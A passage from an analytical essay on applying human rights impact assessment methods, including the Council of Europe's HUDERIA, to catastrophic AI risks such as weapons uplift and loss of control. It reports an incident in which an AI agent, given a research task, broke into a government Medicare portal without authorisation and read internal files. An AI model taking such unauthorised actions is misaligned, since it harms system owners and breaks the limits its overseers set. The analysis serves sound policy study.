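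The Danish Institute for Human Rights, Denmark's national human rights body, has built this into its instructions for assessors. Its *Human Rights Impact Assessment Guidance and Toolbox* (Götzmann, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) contrasts severity with "significance", the measure common in environmental and social impact assessments, which includes probability while severity does not.

*Guidance on HRIA of Digital Activities* (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020), the institute's version for technology companies, suggests grading each part of severity from A to C. A harm gets an A for scope if it affects more than 20% of the population in the area or more than half of an identifiable group. It gets an A for scale if it may cause death, and an A for irremediability if remedy is difficult or impossible. A severe engineered pandemic could get three As before anyone had estimated its probability. An assessor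 following this procedure could therefore put the pandemic at the top of the list even if the likelihood box were empty, as it was in the template completed earlier for a frontier model.

A company's distant connection to a harm would not lower the harm's rank either. Kernell and Veiberg say that a company may deal with a severe harm it is only linked to before a milder one it contributes to. They treat likelihood as a "second order consideration" that matters when a company faces several severe harms and cannot deal with them all at once. The assessor then considers factors such as whether users have the motive and know-how to misuse the product and whether technical barriers would stop them. Researchers who study weapons uplift investigate much the same things, though they use different vocabulary.

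Rights practice is also stricter than cost-benefit analysis. Under the commentary to Principle 11, a company's contributions to human rights do not offset a failure to respect them, so a developer could not excuse raising the risk of a pandemic by pointing to medicines its model might help discover. Taken literally, this rule could also count against useful products, because many tools for biological research add to that risk.

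The severity rule applies only to harms that the assessor examines. Götzmann and colleagues say that probability necessarily influences which issues the assessor selects during initial scoping and the order in which the company takes countermeasures. An assessor who thinks a man-made pandemic is far-fetched can leave it out during scoping, in which case nobody will grade its severity.

Kernell and Veiberg include a foresight exercise by Dunstan Allison-Hope of BSR that offers a partial remedy. The assessor picks a plausible future development, traces its first-, second- and third-order effects, compares them with a list of human rights and then looks for ways to prevent the harms. Allison-Hope's example is a driverless car that traps a wanted person until the police arrive. An assessor could equally start with a model that can find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure. The exercise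 would bring the hazard into the assessment, but the assessor would still need technical tests to find out whether a particular model had that ability.

### The Medicare breach

Loss of control is harder to fit into this view, because the Committee has written nothing about it comparable to its paragraph on weapons. Supporters can point instead to smaller failures that have already affected someone. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) breached an Australian government website.

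Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards typical of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, by finding a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings on the portal, which is run by the agency Services Australia, and created a small test file. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files.

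OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia at an address for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later.

Precursors of loss of control can have identifiable victims, and an assessor could record much of this case on an ordinary assessment form. The form would list Services Australia as the affected party and an intrusion on a known date as the action. Its section on what happens after a harm would cover how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and tell the agency. A company that had considered these points beforehand might at least have arranged a faster way to warn the owners of systems its agents entered.

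But Services Australia is a victim only in a loose sense, because it is an institution and human rights belong to people. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records or personal information. If the agent accessed none, the breach harmed the agency without infringing any patient's privacy. If it had reached patient records, an assessor could have named the people affected and the right at stake, and the agency could have notified them.

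The breach is weak evidence about a lasting loss of control. The agent was working on a task OpenAI had given it, although it used means nobody had authorised. OpenAI found no sign that it had established ongoing access, and Information Age describes no attempt to resist being stopped. In the extreme outcome, a system would have to keep its access while people tried to remove it, and gain power over far more than one server. An analyst cannot estimate the probability of either step from a single incident. Even a long record of such breaches would mainly show how often agents exceed their permissions, and the analyst would still have to estimate how often that leads to something worse. An assessor who can name the owner of one server would also still have to work out how to identify the people at risk from a catastrophe, who could be everyone.

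### Duties on states, models made by companies

Critics say that human rights treaties generally bind states, so the Committee's comment affects a developer only if its government acts. China, home to several leading AI developers, signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it.

Supporters can answer by citing Principle 11 of the United Nations Guiding Principles, under which a company's responsibility to respect human rights does not depend on whether its government meets its duties. A developer therefore has no reason to wait for a law before it looks for catastrophic risks. National law mostly determines whether anyone can force it to look.

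Companies should also treat the risk of contributing to gross human rights abuses as a matter of legal compliance. The United Nations cites as an example companies that faced complicity charges for allegedly supplying chemicals that others used to commit genocide. International criminal law usually requires that the helper knowingly gave practical assistance that had a substantial effect on the crime. A chemical supplier deals with a known customer, but a model developer may not know what an anonymous user is planning. Complicity law would probably apply only to a developer that had ignored clear warnings about a user.

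Some human rights scholars doubt that governments will fill the gap. In *The future of human rights*, Dawes argues that optimists are wrong to think present institutions are ready for existential risks. One of his examples is a 2021 conference in Geneva on conventional weapons. Thirty countries had called for a total ban on autonomous weapons, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel blocked negotiations from starting. This is good evidence that states may not act on a catastrophic risk even after campaigners have described it in human rights terms. But the same governments could also block a treaty written in terms of hazards and probabilities, so the example does not favour either kind of assessment.

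### Weighing small probabilities

The severity rule has a more serious weakness. Suppose a company expects bad medical advice from its chatbot to kill ten people a year. It also estimates a one-in-a-million chance each year that its model will lead to a pandemic that kills a million people, or one expected death a year. An assessor who puts severity first will deal with the pandemic before the medical advice. If new safeguards then cut the chance of a pandemic to one in a billion, the order will stay the same, because the pandemic would be just as severe if it happened.

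The rule also does not specify when a company has done enough about the most severe harm. The United Nations tells companies to turn to the next most severe harm once they have addressed the first. No developer can reduce the chance of a catastrophe to zero, so a company that read this too literally would never get to the medical advice. In practice it would have to decide how much remaining risk to accept, and the Guiding Principles do not provide a figure.

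Supporters have two replies. First, the United Nations says only that low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe harm less priority, so a company could still consider it alongside other reasons, such as the number of people it could save by acting elsewhere. Second, the Committee's tests of reasonable foreseeability and disproportionate burden allow a government to ignore fanciful threats and refuse ruinous precautions. These tests rule out extreme answers, but they do not establish whether one in a million is low enough.

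The rival method, expected value, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. *Democratising Risk* describes decision-making on this basis as hard to justify in the study of existential risk, so human rights lawyers are not alone in lacking an agreed way to weigh unlikely disasters. But an analyst who works with probabilities can at least count a drop in risk from one in a million to one in a billion as an improvement. To do the same, a rights assessor will have to borrow a numerical limit from safety engineering.

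### What "everyone" tells an assessor

Critics also object that "everyone", the answer in the frontier-model template, gives an assessor nothing to act on. In their grading scheme, for example, Kernell and Veiberg ask assessors to look beyond the total and see who is affected, because a harm that reaches 0.1% of a platform's users might reach 25% of a religious minority. A hazard that threatens all of humanity threatens 100% of every group, so an assessor learns nothing from comparing groups.

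The UN Human Rights Committee sometimes requires people to show more than that they belong to a threatened population. Someone who resists deportation because they might be killed must normally show a risk that is "personal in nature". General conditions in the receiving country are enough only "in the most extreme cases". Supporters of the view can argue that a catastrophe is such a case, although the Committee was writing about deporting one person to one country.

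Supporters have a better answer in the Committee's treatment of nuclear weapons. The Committee told states to keep the weapons from spreading, destroy existing stockpiles and guard against accidental use, and it did not need a list of likely victims to do so. Each of these measures concerns the weapon or the people who might get hold of it. An AI developer could likewise protect everyone's right to life by testing its model for dangerous abilities, screening users and restricting access. The right to life would be the reason the developer must act, but the developer would choose those measures by studying the model and its possible attackers, as hazard-based assessors do.

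Knowing more about the people at risk helps a government prepare for a disaster. The Committee asks states to strengthen emergency health services and ensure that people with disabilities can reach essential facilities. A rights assessor could find out which regions lack hospitals or which homes ambulances cannot reach, and a health ministry could act on the findings before an outbreak.

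## The view that assessments should add society, democracy and the rule of law

A severe pandemic could close courts, postpone elections and leave a government ruling by emergency decree for years. An assessor who counted only the people who fell ill or died would miss this damage. Supporters of a wider method want assessors to keep counting affected people and infringed rights, and also to count harm to democracy, the rule of law and society as a whole. They developed these extra categories mainly for political manipulation and automated government decisions, so it is unclear how well the categories suit a pathogen or a runaway AI agent.

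### Harm to a person, a group and a society

In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm by whose interest is set back. One of her examples is a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. If it leads to discrimination against one man, he suffers individual harm. Collective harm is just the sum of the individual harms to everyone in his position. Societal harm is damage to an interest that people of every skin colour share, including those the system never scans, in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

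She applies the same distinction to elections and public administration. A campaign that uses personal data to manipulate some voters also harms citizens who never saw its messages, because the result affects them too. When officials rely on a system whose output they cannot check, nobody can properly answer for whether their decisions are legal. This weakens the rule of law even for people who never deal with a court.

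EU law mostly relies on individuals to challenge such practices by showing that their own rights were infringed. Smuha gives three reasons why this approach misses societal harm. People may not know that an AI system harmed them, or may be unable to prove it, which she calls the knowledge gap problem. They may know about the harm but find it too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit (the threshold problem). Or they may have agreed to the practice in exchange for a service, without considering its effects on others (the egocentrism problem).

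All three problems get worse when AI helps people make weapons. Nobody can know before an outbreak caused by such a weapon that they will be among its victims. Someone whose annual risk of death rises by one in a million has little reason to hire a lawyer. Users who accept a chatbot's terms to get its help cannot accept the risk on behalf of people who have never used it.

Her argument against relying on complaints therefore applies to catastrophic hazards, but her third category, societal harm, fits them less well. By her definitions, the deaths in a pandemic are collective harm, a very large sum of individual losses. She describes societal harm as typically coming from a widespread or repeated practice, often appearing only over the long term, and being harder to see and measure than an oil spill. A pandemic, by contrast, could begin with one user's conversation, and everyone would notice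 it.

Societal harm, which can include a manipulated election that kills no one, also differs from the societal risk that safety engineers measure, which is the risk of many people dying in a single event. For example, a possible explosion that would kill 60 neighbours of a chemical plant is a societal risk even if it would not disrupt the country's courts or elections. An assessment form that adds democracy and the rule of law will still have nowhere to record whether such deaths would occur together.

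Loss of control fits the category better. If people could no longer correct the AI systems running their economy, they would have lost something they held in common, even if those systems kept everyone fed and housed.

Smuha does not want to abandon human rights. She notes that claimants have sometimes used them against society-wide problems, as in the Dutch Urgenda climate case, though courts typically still require harm to an individual. She looks to environmental law for additional remedies. EU law requires an impact assessment for projects likely to affect the environment significantly, and members of the public can comment without showing that a project would harm them personally. A European agency collects independent information about the state of the environment. The Aarhus Convention, an international treaty, also lets people request environmental information from public authorities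 and challenge unlawful decisions, although a UN committee found in 2017 that the EU did not fully comply with its duties on access to justice.

Smuha proposes similar rules for AI. Before using an AI system to help with its decisions, a public authority would have to assess the likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, publish the assessment, and let anyone interested comment. If a frontier developer had to do the same, a virologist could point out a dangerous ability without claiming to be a future victim. The developer might have good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker, and Smuha accepts exceptions to public access for reasons such as national security.

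The new units are hard to measure, as she concedes. She suggests breaking an abstract interest into parts, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index, which compares countries' legal systems. Such an index could show that a country's courts were losing their independence over several years. It would be much harder to show how far one AI system was responsible, and the index would show nothing about an outbreak that had not yet happened.

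### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh offers supporters a more direct link between societal harm and catastrophe. She distinguishes two hypotheses about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The decisive hypothesis concerns a sudden AI takeover, while the accumulative hypothesis concerns a slow build-up of smaller harms.

The accumulative hypothesis depends on three features of complex systems. A small change can have a disproportionate effect, trouble in one part can spread to others, and an effect can feed back into its own cause. The paper proposing the hypothesis illustrates these features with a scenario set in 2035. Deepfakes make it nearly impossible to tell real events from invented ones. Criminals hack household devices and link them into networks for attacking infrastructure, governments watch their citizens constantly, and AI-designed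 financial products make markets fragile. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who have stopped trusting institutions riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

This story includes some weapons uplift, because private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. But this is one of several developments, and the blackout sets off the collapse.

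If Kasirzadeh is right, an assessor who stops a manipulative or intrusive system also reduces existential risk, even if the assessment doesn't mention catastrophe. She argues that researchers should therefore stop treating social and existential risks as separate subjects. This would suit supporters of a wider method, since rights assessors already know several of the harms in her scenario.

There is little evidence for the hypothesis so far. Kasirzadeh's scenario is invented, and she gives no probability for it. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route less likely than the decisive one, and proposes testing the hypothesis with computer simulations. She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains. The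 pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but most economies and governments recovered, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be irreversible.

Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical threshold lies, so an assessor can't tell how much a particular harm matters. Suppose that 500 AI systems each add one in 10,000 to the annual chance of a lasting national blackout. Each system's assessor could reasonably call its contribution negligible, but together the systems add about one in 20, and interactions between them could make the true total higher. Somebody has to examine the systems together, so she recommends a network of local and regional oversight bodies and a regularly updated checklist on which developers would record how their projects contribute to the overall risk.

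### HUDERIA's elements and areas of concern

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is guidance that sets out a procedure for assessing how AI systems affect democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, drafted the original proposal, including a numerical scoring index from 2022, but assessors using the adopted version can choose how to combine the variables.

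The Council of Europe's AI committee adopted the *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* in November 2024. That version already contained the current elements and steps, but the detailed lists of risk factors and areas of concern did not yet exist. The Council's Committee of Ministers approved those lists, known as the COBRA model, in February 2026.

HUDERIA has four elements:

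1. Context-based risk analysis (COBRA) gathers information about the system and its setting, and helps the assessor decide how much further work to do.
2. Stakeholder engagement brings in the views of people the system may affect.
3. The risk and impact assessment examines each harm in more detail.
4. The mitigation plan sets out how to prevent or repair the harms, and the assessor reviews it as the system and its surroundings change.

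COBRA has four steps. The assessor does background research, called preliminary scoping, then analyses risk factors, maps the possible impacts, and performs triage, sorting systems by how much further assessment they need. The summary on the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* web page leaves out scoping and lists only the other three steps.

HUDERIA has no legal effect, and the Council of Europe does not intend it as an aid to interpreting its own treaty on AI. The COBRA lists do not set minimum standards. Governments and companies can adopt the whole procedure, rearrange it or borrow parts of it.

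An assessor can map impacts by working through 17 areas of concern. The first 15 are physical and mental integrity, liberty, justice, privacy, equality, belief, expression, assembly, property, education, culture, work, health and social security, children, and the environment. The last two are democracy and the rule of law.

### Areas 16 and 17

HUDERIA goes most clearly beyond the individual in its advice on calibration, which means combining severity and probability into a level of risk. For human rights, assessors may consider grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many. For democracy and the rule of law, they may consider wide and long-lasting effects on "persons, institutions and society in general". An assessor who follows this advice can record damage to a court system without identifying individual victims.

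The advice on human rights does not mention grave harm to a great many people, presumably because such harm seemed an obvious priority. It is obvious when the harm is likely, but an assessor who puts the chance at one in a million has to decide without guidance how much the size of the harm should count.

The description of democracy in area 16 is narrower than the calibration advice. The Council of Europe explains democracy largely through individuals' rights to take part in public affairs, vote in free elections and run for office. It also mentions independent media and a range of political parties, which are features of a whole political system. But it describes the main AI risks, such as disinformation, manipulation and intimidation, by their effects on individuals' ability to form opinions and to access public debate and elections. An assessor could fill in area 16 for a manipulated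 election by listing the voters' rights it affects, without considering whether the country would still be a democracy afterwards.

Area 17 concerns institutions much more directly. It covers a system of government in which everyone, including the state, is accountable to the law, and institutions such as courts, legislatures, ombudsmen and anti-corruption bodies. The possible risks include damage to the separation of powers, judicial independence and oversight of the executive, and one of the causes is insufficient human oversight of AI. The area would clearly include an AI system that had taken over part of a government's work and that no court or minister could stop.

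An assessment of an engineered pandemic could record postponed elections and emergency rule under areas 16 and 17, but it would record the deaths under area 1, physical and mental integrity. None of the 17 areas has the right to life in its title, though the right appears in the lists of treaty articles attached to areas 1 and 15. The description of area 1 covers matters such as the use of force by police and the treatment of people in custody, and its examples of AI risks include faulty design, manipulation and opaque decisions. By contrast, the UN Human Rights Committee's comment on the right to life has a separate paragraph on weapons of mass destruction.

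Another COBRA list matches sectors of the economy with areas of concern, but it largely omits society, democracy and the rule of law for private companies. It covers 16 kinds of essential private service and pairs none of them with democracy or the rule of law. For information technology and networks, the natural heading for a general-purpose model, it lists privacy, equality, expression, property, education, culture and children. For private energy management it lists only equality, so an assessor who relied on it would not be prompted to consider deaths in a blackout like the one in Kasirzadeh's scenario. However, the list does include democracy for media and elections, and COBRA's questions about a system's scale refer assessors to areas 16 and 17 whatever the sector.

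### Two hazards in COBRA

The Methodology and the COBRA model do not mention weapons, catastrophe or loss of control, so an assessor has to enter these hazards under more general headings. For example, a company about to release a frontier model may face two concerns. One is that the model might help a novice make a pathogen. The other is that customers will run it as an agent with broad permissions, and that people might eventually be unable to stop it.

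In HUDERIA's preliminary scoping, the assessor describes the system's purpose and the degree of human intervention, then identifies people who may be affected by the system or who "may affect" it. The second group can include an attacker, and the Article 27 template has no box for one. The affected group is still everyone. HUDERIA suggests that the assessment team include expertise in security, AI risks and the testing of AI systems, but not biology, and a team without a biologist might not think of the pathogen.

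In the second step, the assessor looks for risk factors, which the Council of Europe defines as properties of a system or its context that affect the probability of harm. This partly answers the complaint that a dangerous model and a harmless one look the same on a rights assessment, because the ability to coach someone through laboratory work is a risk factor. The table shows the closest questions, with their COBRA codes and the answers an assessor might give.

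| Question | Weapons uplift | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| How many people could the system affect, where and for how long? (A.3.1 to A.3.3) | Possibly everyone, with permanent effects | Possibly everyone, with permanent effects |
| Why might malicious actors misuse or break into it? (B.4.1) | To get help with a pathogen | To take over an agent that has wide access |
| Can people override it, and do built-in limits keep it within its intended scope? (B.6.6) | Of little relevance, since the attacker is a person | The central question |
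| Could someone repurpose it? (B.6.7) | Yes, because skills useful in medicine also help an attacker | Yes, if a customer gives it new tools or permissions |
| How autonomously does it operate? (C.5.1) | It only needs to answer questions | It acts for long periods with little supervision |
| What if it malfunctions or someone misuses it? (C.6.1) | Misuse could lead to an outbreak | A malfunction could be hard to stop |
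| How close is it to decisions or actions that affect rights? (C.7.1) | It informs an attacker's actions, several steps before any harm | It takes actions itself |

Question B.6.6 would have been useful before the Medicare breach, in which an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a government portal. An assessor who checked the agent's built-in limits might have found that those limits did not keep it to its task. But the question is about systems that make or substantially inform decisions affecting human rights, so a team could have thought that it didn't cover an internal research agent.

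The question about repurposing mentions "dual-use" technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, but its only example is a face-recognition login system adapted to find petty criminals at a concert. COBRA also covers whether developers have properly evaluated their model, but not whether it has any particular dangerous ability. The company could honestly report extensive tests of accuracy and bias without having tested whether the model could help someone build weapons.

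In the third step, the assessor maps the impacts and gives each one an initial rating for scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Both hazards would get the most serious ratings for the first three. Probability is the difficulty. According to the Methodology, it generally depends on the kind, quantity and quality of information that a risk is likely to occur. An assessor who took this literally would rate an unprecedented hazard as improbable just because there was little information about it. Britain's safety regulator avoids this mistake by not treating a lack of evidence for a risk as evidence that the risk is absent.

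An assessor could then drop either hazard at triage. According to the Council of Europe, an assessor can skip the rest of HUDERIA if the system will probably not affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and could also do so if the identified impacts are "insignificant or unlikely". A catastrophic hazard is never insignificant, but it is usually unlikely, and the passage read literally lets an assessor stop for that reason alone. The UN's guide to the Guiding Principles does not accept low probability as a sufficient reason to give a severe harm less priority.

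A defender of HUDERIA could say that this reading is uncharitable, because the passage permits the assessor to stop but does not require it, and is meant to spare the makers of low-risk systems paperwork. The Council adds that serious potential impacts may justify further measures. An assessor who continued with the pathogen scenario would therefore be following the guidance as faithfully as one who stopped. This is a weakness in a procedure for deciding which systems deserve more attention, because two competent assessors could agree on all the facts about a model and still reach opposite results.

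Triage also contains HUDERIA's closest match to weapons uplift. Under the heading "zero questions", assessors consider whether an AI system should exist at all, including any "marginal risk" it adds to the current situation, and uplift is one such risk. The zero questions also cover misuse beyond the system's intended purpose. However, their overall aim is to determine whether the benefits outweigh the risks, so a developer could offset a risk to human rights with a benefit, which the UN Guiding Principles do not allow. HUDERIA partly guards against this because it requires the assessor to consider separately whether using the system is incompatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

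Even if loss of control passes triage, nobody could carry out the mitigation plan once people had lost control of the system. The plan ranks four responses: avoiding a harm, reducing it, restoring people to their earlier position and compensating them. Reviews then continue until the organisation retires the system. These steps are useful while the organisation can still change or switch off the system, and a review might catch early signs that an agent was exceeding its permissions.

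### Cumulative effects

HUDERIA's third element, the detailed assessment, is the best place to consider the slow decline that Kasirzadeh describes. When estimating scope, assessors consider a system's cumulative or aggregate effects on people now and in the future. The Council of Europe suggests three "big picture" questions. Could the system contribute to wider harm when it operates alongside others with similar functions? Could it reinforce old injustices in ways that have further effects? Could it, combined with other systems, add to aggregate damage, for example to the environment or public health?

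The first and third of these would help with the 500 systems that each slightly raise the chance of a blackout. But assessors normally reach the detailed assessment only after triage. If the assessors of all 500 systems had already judged their own system's impact insignificant or unlikely, none of them would go on to ask about the combined impact. A COBRA question about how long a system's effects could last might prompt some of them to think further ahead, and the Council allows assessors to change the order of the elements. Asking about cumulative effects before triage would be a simple improvement.

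Even then, each assessor would need to know what the other 499 systems do. A company can't easily find out how much its competitors' trading programs or chatbots have already weakened markets or public trust. The public body Smuha proposes to monitor AI's effects on society would supply some of this information, but HUDERIA does not create such a body.

### Can anyone make the wider method work?

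In 2021, before HUDERIA existed, *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights*, by Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, welcomed the plan for a combined assessment. In the Council of Europe's public consultation, 81% of respondents chose such assessments as a way to govern AI, compared with 70% for audits. But the two organisations doubted that the plan would be easy to carry out, because there were few robust empirical methods for predicting an algorithm's effects before deployment. They also feared that the assessments might be done only for show, or that companies would use them in bad faith to justify systems they had already decided to build.

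They expected more methods to appear once the law required assessments, and they recommended a statutory basis because an assessment report does not by itself oblige anyone to change anything. The Council chose non-binding guidance, so HUDERIA imposes no legal obligation on its own, though a government could make it compulsory. Some of the working materials were unfinished when the Council published the combined text in April 2026. It planned to complete the questions for identifying stakeholders and the guidance on roles and responsibilities later that year.

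HUDERIA also leaves out much of the procedure that Smuha wanted. Her assessment would be mandatory and public, and anyone could comment on it. Under HUDERIA, stakeholder engagement is optional and centres on people whom the system may affect, while publication of the findings is one of several criteria that "may serve as guidance". The Council added democracy and the rule of law to what is assessed, but did not give ordinary citizens the right to intervene on their behalf. That right might matter more than the two added areas when a hazard has no identifiable victims.

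The main reply to these criticisms is that HUDERIA is meant to be incomplete. The Council of Europe calls its lists illustrative, non-exhaustive and open-ended, and expects them to change with technology and law. An assessor can add a question about pathogens or an eighteenth area of concern. Data & Society and its partner had themselves asked for some parts to stay open, so that assessors could develop new methods and learn about harms specific to particular sectors. The fact that HUDERIA never mentions catastrophic risks therefore does not mean that it excludes them.

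The reply defends the drafters better than it reassures readers about the results. The lists give assessors several places to record weapons uplift, but nothing in them prompts an assessor who has never thought about it. By contrast, developers who follow the EU's code of practice for the most capable models must always assess both hazards.

A government that adopted HUDERIA could close some of these gaps in its own version, since the Council allows domestic law to define the levels of risk in more detail. The government could, for example, forbid assessors to stop at triage just because a harm is unlikely, if that harm might be irreversible and kill very large numbers of people. To apply that rule to a frontier model, assessors would need to know whether the model could contribute to such a harm, so the government would also have to require tests for dangerous capabilities.

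## The view that catastrophe should not set the terms of assessment

Many human rights advocates want to keep the current assessment form, which counts affected people, decisions and infringed rights, because AI systems already harm people whom an assessor can find and interview. They think a new category for speculative harm to everyone would take attention and authority away from those people.

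### The case for leaving the units alone

Rights impact assessments suit the harms these advocates care about. *Why we need human rights impact assessments for AI*, from the digital rights organisation Access Now, cites a fraud-detection algorithm that led the Dutch tax authorities to falsely accuse and penalise thousands of people, many from minorities or on low incomes. An assessor could have named the claimants, the decision and the rights at stake. Access Now also wants affected people to be able to trigger an investigation by reporting harms. This would help wrongly accused claimants but not the victims of a future pandemic, who have no harm to report yet.

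*Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, a Just Security essay by human rights advocates, complains that the debate on AI risk leaves out the people AI will affect most, including migrants, disabled people and racialised groups. It argues that governments can deal with harms to these groups through existing human rights standards, including impact assessments, and don't necessarily need "a whole new approach to governance". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, makes the complaint more sharply in an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She says that if society waits for a threat that also endangers the most privileged person in the world, it implies that threats to everyone else don't matter until then.

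The severity rule makes this worry somewhat reasonable. A catastrophe would always rank first, so a developer could neglect the users it harms every day and say that it was following the rules.

Letting catastrophe set the terms of assessment could also shift authority. Domino and Weedon argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026) that when people treat risk as something inside a model, managing it becomes a job for AI companies and the technical experts who evaluate their systems. A claimant who can tell an assessor what a suspended payment did to her family can't help measure whether a model can explain how to grow a virus.

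Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* (2024) objects on principle, describing many groups that work on existential risk as "radically utilitarian" and therefore at odds with human rights. Someone who ranks risks only by expected deaths can let a tiny chance of killing everyone outweigh the certain deaths of several thousand people. Rights are partly meant to prevent such trade-offs. But concern about catastrophe doesn't depend on ranking risks this way, since the UN Human Rights Committee based its demands about weapons of mass destruction on the right to life.

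The case is weakest where it treats catastrophe as a worry for the privileged. In 2023, two Amnesty International staff members wrote that nobody could predict all the harms of generative AI, but that marginalised communities were the most likely to suffer them. Those communities are probably the most likely to suffer in pandemics as well. People in a district without a hospital have more to fear from an engineered virus than people in a rich suburb, so concern for marginalised people is also a reason to assess that risk.

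### Improbable, unassessable or distracting

Critics of catastrophic scenarios often conflate three claims: that the scenarios are improbable, that nobody can assess them, and that focusing on them draws attention away from other harms. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the other two.

Access Now combined two of them in 2024, when it wrote that fear-mongering over "science fiction risks that will never materialize" was draining regulators' energy. It gave no argument for why they never would. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, was more careful. She called the destruction of humanity by AI "very unlikely and speculative", partly because she doubts that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values (quoted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, 2025). Her reason applies to loss of control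 but not to weapons uplift, where the user is the one who intends to kill.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but that its committee did not rule out catastrophic risks.

The UN Guiding Principles, which Access Now relies on, put severity before likelihood. A group that accepts them can't dismiss catastrophic AI risks just because they are improbable. It would have to show that the chance is too remote to count as a foreseeable risk at all.

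The claim that nobody can assess these risks is mostly implied, through words such as "speculative". *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this kind of dismissal, quotes a *Washington Post* article that called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical". In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable.

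Domino and Weedon's more considered argument is that seemingly objective measurements of a model's risk reflect human choices about what to name, measure and address. This is a good reason to ask who made those choices, but it doesn't make measurement impossible. The researchers who tested novices in a laboratory chose the tasks, and they still learned that the experts had greatly overestimated how many people would succeed with AI.

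The claim that a catastrophe is improbable also contradicts the claim that nobody can estimate its probability. Access Now wants assessments partly because it expects that "new risks will emerge" as AI systems become more powerful, so it doesn't treat uncertainty as a reason to avoid them.

The crowding-out claim doesn't depend on the other two. Someone who thought an engineered pandemic quite likely could still believe that talking about it hurts welfare claimants. Just Security's essay makes the claim when it calls AI safety a "distraction" from AI's unequal effects. Swoboda and colleagues report that Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch made a related recommendation in 2023, to concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. The crowding-out claim is the most important of the three for the design of assessments, and researchers have tested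 part of it.

### An experiment with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited participants through a commercial survey platform and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

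Each participant in the main groups read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and another about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be.

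As intended, the existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third studies. If the distraction claim were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed among people who read the existential headlines.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
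|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

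A p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they tested many hypotheses, which makes flukes more likely. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact, which narrowly misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance and deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. The drop did not recur in the third study, which had more participants, each of whom rated every statement instead of one per category. However, half the participants in the second study were British and none in the third were, which might explain the different results.

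The experiments measured reactions to five headlines, and years of news coverage could have a different effect. Hoes cautiously concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems.

Research on campaigning also suggests that talk of extinction has limited influence on the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults by Social Change Lab in March 2026, in which talk of extinction did least to make people willing to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, say that public concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If warnings of extinction move so few people, they have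 probably not taken much public support away from other causes.

### Budgets and legal priorities

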